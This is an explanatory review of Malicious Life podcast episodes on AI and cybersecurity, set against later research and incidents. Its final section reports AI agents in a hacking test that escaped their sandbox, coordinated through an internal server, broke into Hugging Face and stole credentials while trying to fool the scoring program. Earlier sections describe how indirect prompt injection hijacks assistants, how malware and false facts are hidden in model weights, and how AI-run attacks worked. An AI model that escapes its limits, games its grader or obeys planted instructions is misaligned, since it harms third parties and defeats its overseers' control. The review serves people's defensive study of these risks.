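Sahar Abdelnabi discussed indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in an email, web page or file that it reads. For example, if an assistant can read and send your email, a stranger can send you a message containing instructions for the assistant. If the assistant follows them, the stranger can use it to do whatever you have allowed it to do.

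In the September 2023 Malicious Life episode, Abdelnabi attributed the weakness to having "one channel for data and instructions". The application combines the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved page into one stream of text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model to ignore orders after that mark, but this is only learned behavior, and unusual wording can break it. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, when programs pasted visitors' input into their commands. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately. Abdelnabi pointed out that prompts have no formal grammar that would allow this. They can be in any language and take any form, and an ordinary sentence in an email may look just like an order.

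Her team tested the idea on Bing's chat assistant by hiding text in a web page. The text was in a zero-size font or the same colour as the background, so Bing could read it but a person would not see it. The narrator said they had used "a local instance" of Bing, but only the web page was on the researchers' computer, and Bing itself ran on Microsoft's servers.

The paper behind the interview is *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Kai Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues. In one demonstration, hidden instructions made the assistant coax the user into giving their name and pass it to the attacker through a link. The researchers also showed that such instructions could distort a summary, disable the assistant's search function or make an email assistant send copies of the malicious message to the user's contacts.

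Abdelnabi thought this was one of the few times in machine-learning security when one could say that "attackers can do this now", and that they needed only to write English sentences. The narrator added that an assistant might obey a malicious email while its owner was asleep. He called this theoretical, but researchers from the security company Zenity have since come close to it. According to MITRE, they found that Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, indexed every email that arrived, even if nobody opened it. They sent an email with false bank details for a supplier. When an employee asked Copilot for the supplier's account, it could give the attacker's instead, though the employee would still have had to make the payment.

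Abdelnabi's team proposed two possible defences, more training with human feedback or a second program that checks incoming text for instructions but cannot carry them out. The show presented both as theoretical, and Abdelnabi repeatedly stressed how hard the problem is. Attackers can disguise an instruction as computer code or hide it in an image. Training with human feedback also had a poor record, since the model behind Bing had already been through it.

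### Did ChatGPT "only become more resilient"?

The narrator said that users already had to be "terribly clever" to trick a chatbot directly, and that because ChatGPT was less than a year old, it would "only become more resilient from here". Sawyer contradicted the first claim a month later, observing that many of the people who had publicly broken chatbots were simply good with language.

Jailbreaking has become harder, at least for the most dangerous requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological questions in the earlier model, and more than seven hours in the later one. But they broke the safeguards of every system they tested. NIST wrote in March 2025 that current models "remain highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection.

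Indirect injection looks worse, mainly because assistants can now do more. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never eliminate the weakness the way they did SQL injection, and advised them to limit the damage instead. OpenAI wrote the same month that it didn't expect a complete solution, and compared the problem to scams. In November Anthropic had reported that attacks on its browser assistant succeeded about 1% of the time with its newest model, which it still called a meaningful risk. An attacker who can plant the same text on thousands of pages doesn't need a high success rate.

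Checking programs of the kind Abdelnabi's team proposed have improved, but they are often language models themselves, so an attacker can try to fool both the checker and the assistant. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of several had reported attack success rates near zero. Another approach is to train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above any other text it reads. Eric Wallace, the guest of the 2022 episode on language models, led early work on this at OpenAI. This training makes attacks harder, but the model may not always follow the ranking it has learned.

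A more promising method is to assume that the model will be fooled and design the system accordingly. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The second reads the emails and web pages but can't take any action, and returns only pieces of data, such as an address. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse to send a private file to an address a stranger supplied. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected one.

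This comes close to the two channels that Abdelnabi found missing, although they are in the software around the model, not in the model itself. However, somebody has to write the rules about what may go where, and a web page that contains lies will still lead to a false summary. The separation also suits jobs that a program can plan in advance better than open-ended ones, where the next step depends on what the assistant has just read.

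### Malware in the weights

In a project called MaleficNet, Briland Hitaj, Fernando Perez-Cruz and their colleagues hid malicious files in the weights of neural networks, which still worked normally. They imagined an attacker who downloads a free model, adds malware and republishes it for others to use.

They borrowed the method from third-generation mobile phones, which share a radio band by giving each signal its own code. The method spreads every bit of the malware over many weights, and each weight carries traces of many bits, so the narrator's picture of malware cut into a million pieces, each "just a 0 or a 1", isn't quite right. Suppose that one bit nudges 10,000 weights up or down in a secret pattern, each by a twentieth of a typical weight. Each nudge is too small to notice, but for someone who knows the pattern, the nudges add up to 500 times a typical weight. The original weights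 don't follow the pattern, so they largely cancel out, leaving a total of around 100 times a typical weight, and the hidden bit stands out clearly.

According to the August Malicious Life episode, the researchers hid 12 pieces of malware, from a few kilobytes to a couple of megabytes, in model weights. They then checked the files with a service that combines 32 malware scanners, and none found anything. This is not very surprising, since scanners mostly look for known sequences of bytes, and the method leaves none in the file. The test also covered only malware that was still hidden. To do any harm, the malware has to be extracted from the weights and run, which gives ordinary security software another chance to catch it.

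Spreading the bits also makes the malware hard to remove. If a defender sets 1% of the weights to zero, each bit loses only about 1% of its signal. Fine-tuning changes many weights, but the changes are unrelated to the secret pattern, so most of them cancel out. An error-correcting code stores the message with enough redundancy to repair the bits that still flip. In the researchers' test, the Stuxnet worm survived light pruning of an image network.

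The malware did not survive what the September episode called model compression, which removed whole neurons, but this also damaged the network. The narrator called pruning a way to detect malware, but pruning can only destroy it, so a defender who prunes a model never learns whether it was infected. Hitaj also suggested downloading models only from trusted sources, using watermarks that prove who made them, and developing new kinds of scanner.

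The show was wrong about how the malware starts. Perez-Cruz imagined a homework chatbot for history students that releases its malware when somebody types "Lincoln", and the narrator explained that the model "knows to trigger" the extraction and run the code. A trigger word can't do this on its own. A network only does arithmetic with its weights and never runs them as a program, so separate code has to read the weights, reassemble the file and start it. Perez-Cruz's example could still work, because his attacker supplies the whole application and can include that code. The team's 2024 follow-up, *Do You Trust Your Model?*, demonstrated a network file that unpacks and runs its own malware. This is possible because some common model file formats can contain code that runs when somebody loads the file.

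Real attackers have used that loophole without hiding anything in the weights. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, that contained harmful code, some of which gave an outsider control of the user's computer. Some of the uploads may have been researchers' experiments. In early 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models there that the site's scanner had missed because their makers had packed the files in an unusual way. No criminal use of MaleficNet's method seems to have been reported, and attackers have little reason to use it as long as the simpler trick works.

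Attackers can exploit people's trust in a name. MITRE describes a researcher who registered an account on Hugging Face in a company's name. Employees thought it was real, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and alter. He put a remote-control program into one of them, and the model kept working normally. In another exercise, researchers changed a language model's weights to make it output that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name similar to the original's. Its score on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1%. A malware scanner would not catch the change, because the file contained no malicious code.

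Safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face now promotes, is a simpler defence against hidden programs than pruning. It stores only numbers, not code. Someone could still hide a virus in the weights, but loading the model wouldn't start it.

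## Does AI help attackers or defenders more, according to the show?

Levi's narration in the August 2023 episode of Malicious Life presented generative AI as the latest "seismic shift" in cybersecurity. It followed two earlier shocks, the American-Israeli worm that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant and the Russian espionage campaign of 2020, which used one software supplier to reach its customers. Both of those were attacks. For the third shock, Levi pointed to that month's Black Hat conference, where 16 talks in two days had dealt with AI. This shows how interested the industry was, not what attackers had done. (He also overstated the 2020 campaign, which he said had breached 18,000 organisations. About that many installed the tampered software, but by the White House's count the attackers went on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.)

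A month later, the narrator said there was "really no debate" that defenders used AI far better than attackers did. A few sentences later, he said AI could cause far more disruption in cyberspace than any solution found so far could prevent. Both could be true, since the first statement is about 2023 and the second is about the future, but the second has held up better.

### An attack written by AI

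Gil Gekker and his colleagues at Check Point wanted to carry out a cyberattack without writing any of it themselves. ChatGPT wrote the phishing email and the malicious code for the attached spreadsheet. Codex, an OpenAI model made for programming, wrote the program that gave the attacker control of the victim's computer. The researchers published the result in *OpwnAI* (Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen, 2022) less than three weeks after ChatGPT came out.

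The experiment showed that the models could produce every part of a working attack from requests in plain English. It did not show that a beginner could use them to build one, because the testers were professionals who knew which parts they needed and could recognize poor code. The attack was also not especially dangerous. Ben-Moshe and colleagues wrote that "simple procedures" would stop it. The episode left this out, though Gekker did say on air that making the attack much more dangerous would have taken perhaps two more weeks.

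The narrator thought real attackers were unlikely to have AI write everything. He expected them to use it for single steps, such as an email in good English or code they couldn't write, and most of all to work faster and reach more victims. But he was careless about the speed, saying the whole story had taken "the better part of an afternoon" when Gekker had just said that the spreadsheet code alone took about a day. Gekker made the bolder forecast that AI would become better than "at least the median hacker".

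### WormGPT and "Wolf News"

The September Malicious Life episode gave two main examples of criminals and propagandists already using generative AI. One was WormGPT, a chatbot sold on the dark web for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier. The narrator quoted a researcher who described it as similar to ChatGPT but without ethical limits. Its seller had closed it in August 2023, before the episode came out, complaining of the publicity. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined newer bots sold under the same name and found they were ordinary models, Grok and Mixtral, with jailbreak instructions added.

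The other example was Dragonbridge, a disinformation group aligned with the Chinese government. In February 2023, analysts at Graphika came across clips from an unknown broadcaster, "Wolf News", whose presenter's lips didn't match her words. The Wolf News presenters also appeared in marketing videos for a freight company and a firm that handles wills, because all the videos were made with the same commercial software.

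In August the narrator had warned of disinformation of unprecedented scale and sophistication. Wolf News was a poor example, since Graphika found that none of its clips had more than 300 views. AI had made the videos cheap to produce, but the group still had to find viewers.

### Manipulation by digital twins

Ben Sawyer and Matthew Canham worried more about people's trust in AI assistants than about malware. They called these assistants, which act online on a person's behalf, digital twins. Sawyer told the Black Hat audience that people are "ready to love and fear things that aren't even alive", according to SC Media's *AI ‘evil twins’ may already be manipulating human nature*. As an assistant becomes more useful, its owner relies on it more, which gives more influence to whoever controls it.

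For example, Canham said on the show that studies had found people rate synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones, and like a face better if it contains some of their own, say 20%. An assistant with webcam access could therefore blend its owner's features into the face it displays.

The first finding probably comes from Nightingale and Farid (2022), *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. Their participants rated trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, giving synthetic faces an average of 4.82 and real ones 4.48. The difference is small, and people who rate a face as slightly more trustworthy won't necessarily hand over a password.

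Sawyer thought language models might already be as manipulative as the most manipulative person any of us has met. Such people are rare, but an attacker could cheaply run thousands of copies of a model and send them into many parts of one victim's life. Sawyer said this was his early view, "without having published in the space yet". Canham added that intelligence is no protection, because clever people are better at inventing reasons for what their biases make them do.

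Two years later, Sawyer and Canham said at Black Hat that they had been "right about everything but the speed" (*Evil Digital Twin, Too*, 2025). They had expected their predictions to come true in five years, but counted them all as fulfilled after 30 months. Their slides list "LLMs more persuasive than humans" among the successes, but include no persuasion experiment of their own. The slides also cite a 1,265% increase in phishing emails, a figure they credit to a security company. That figure doesn't show how many of the emails a language model wrote.

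Salvi and colleagues have since tested AI persuasion properly. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), they had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person.

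*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the listener made them little more persuasive. Filling them with factual claims worked much better, and the more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

Sawyer was therefore probably right that cheap copies of a good persuader were coming. The evidence is mixed on whether knowing its owner makes a twin much more persuasive. Both studies measured political or social opinions after a short conversation, so they could not show what happens after months with a trusted companion.

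The show based this on one case, that of a Belgian man whom newspapers called Pierre. He had confided his fears about climate change to Eliza, a chatbot on the Chai app. By his widow's account, the conversations became a kind of love affair, and Eliza wrote that the two of them would live together in paradise. He killed himself soon afterwards.

Canham then imagined an attacker who looks for people who are already vulnerable and uses an AI companion to nudge them towards harm. The Belgian case only partly supports this, because nobody is known to have steered Eliza. It is better evidence that a chatbot can do harm without an attacker.

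### Were defenders really ahead?

The September Malicious Life episode gave a few examples of defenders using generative AI. Gekker's team had Codex write a script that checks a suspicious file against VirusTotal, a large database of malware scans. Gekker also described analysts pasting malicious code into ChatGPT and asking what the code does. Attackers deliberately make such code hard to read, and working it out by hand used to take a couple of hours.

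The narrator then mentioned spam filters and network monitors, and concluded that there was "no debate" that defenders used AI better. He cited no evidence, and listing defenders' tools doesn't show that they use AI better than attackers do. Spam filters had used machine learning for about two decades before ChatGPT. If they count, the claim was probably true in 2023, but then it has little to do with generative AI, the subject of the episode. Ben-Moshe and colleagues had been less confident nine months earlier. They admitted that better free versions of their defensive scripts already existed, and warned that defenders might end up "one step behind the attackers".

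### Wasting the scammer's time

The show gave more time to a more unusual defence, Jolly Roger, a set of bots that answer unwanted calls and keep the caller talking. Roger Anderson, a telephone engineer who hates telemarketers, had the idea in 2014. At first the bots played recordings of his friends and family. About a hundred clips were enough for one character, who might complain about a broken fridge or ask the caller to keep talking while a bee sat on him.

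In 2023 Anderson connected the bots to ChatGPT. One program turns the caller's speech into text, ChatGPT writes a reply in the voice of a character such as an old man or a secret agent, and another program reads it out in a cloned voice. Anderson had to word his instructions carefully to keep ChatGPT from being helpful and efficient, as it tends to be.

He said a call kept a telemarketer busy for 8 to 12 minutes, during which they couldn't call anyone else. At ten minutes each, a thousand calls would take up about 167 hours of telemarketers' time.

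The narrator called this social engineering active defense, which means deceiving scammers to waste their time or expose them. His other examples included the YouTuber Kitboga, who kept one scammer on the phone for ten hours, and a researcher whose fake email accounts answered spam with a link that collected identifying details about the computer of any spammer who clicked it. He also praised a programmer whose bot had in effect carried out denial-of-service attacks on malicious websites, flooding them with traffic. Unlike answering a nuisance call, such floods are illegal in many countries even when the target is a criminal, and fraudulent pages often sit on innocent people's hacked websites.

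Canham expected these methods to lead to "AI against AI", with one system sending phishing messages and another replying only to waste the sender's resources. The narrator ended the episode by describing a war of attrition between good and bad AI that people would only watch, or not notice at all. However, Jolly Roger works because a scammer's time is valuable. If the scammer is also a bot, it loses only some computing power in a wasted hour, and the defender's bot uses some too.

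### Attacks run by AI

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the first large attack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had jailbroken Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The attackers chose about 30 targets, and the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. A person made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few break-ins succeeded. The AI also sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

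Most attackers were not working like this yet. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 69% had used Anthropic's models to develop attack tools, but only 6.5% had used them to move between computers inside a victim's network. This fits the prediction by the show's narrator that attackers would use AI for single steps.

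But the share of users rated medium risk or higher on Anthropic's own score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues thought better detection might explain part of the rise, though they also saw more low- and medium-skilled attackers using AI during live break-ins.

By the summer of 2026, individuals were carrying out attacks that had recently required a team. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports that Anthropic found attackers who completed a break-in within two or three hours and handled dozens of victims at once. One group, which included two undergraduates, had attacked about 50 organisations. None of the break-ins used a new technique. The attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords and devices with outdated software, so ordinary precautions would still have stopped many of the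 break-ins.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes a spying operation, probably Russian, whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. In the past, attackers lost time and money when security products began to recognise their malware. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted this burden back to the defenders, though it added "at least in theory". The case supports Israel Barak's advice on the show in 2021 that lists of known threats are not enough.

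Some specialists think the danger is exaggerated. In November 2025, after Google described five pieces of malware that used or came from language models, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the progress "painfully slow". Anthropic's reports also call for some caution, because they cover only its own users and Anthropic says it picked the most notable cases rather than typical ones. The company also sells AI to defenders, so it has some interest in the threat seeming large, although it probably dislikes reporting that criminals use its product.

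The sceptics were right that AI had produced few new kinds of malware, but that matters less if a student can now use the old kinds against 50 organisations. Gekker's forecast about the median hacker has come true.

### AI that finds flaws

AI also finds weaknesses in software, which ought to help both sides. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic was studying the model to design safeguards before releasing it widely. Attackers were already searching for flaws with less capable models. According to Riley, the group with the two undergraduates used AI to examine network devices and in one month found more than a dozen possible flaws that the makers didn't know about.

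A developer who learns of a flaw first can fix it before anyone exploits it. But someone has to write the patch, test it and get customers to install it, and an attacker needs only one flaw that is still open. The show's 2023 episodes discussed using AI to write and read malware, but not whether developers can patch flaws before attackers exploit them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the model repository Hugging Face discovered that an "autonomous AI agent system" had entered its internal systems and taken some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability and had reduced their usual refusals to do so.

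In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server and used it to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages this way and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

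OpenAI first thought the agents had been looking for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that this was mostly not the reason. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. But a paper about ExploitGym gave them the impression that the scoring program also checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores, as OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

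The attacks in the show's 2023 episodes generally had a person behind them, who wanted money, secrets or influence and used AI as a tool or a target. Hugging Face at first assumed that a person was behind its attack too, and wondered whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or a free one. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that showed AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". People were still responsible for the conditions, since OpenAI chose the test and weakened the safeguards, and one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, more than a month before the attack.

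The defenders also relied on AI. A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped spot the intrusion, and other AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would normally have taken people days. The staff first gave this material to leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked it because it was full of real attack code. The staff had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own computers instead. Filters meant to stop attackers had therefore delayed the defenders, while the attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards.

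This came close to the AI-against-AI contest the show had predicted, but people took an active part. Hugging Face's staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also changed the alarm system so that a serious alert now reaches a person within minutes, on any day of the week.
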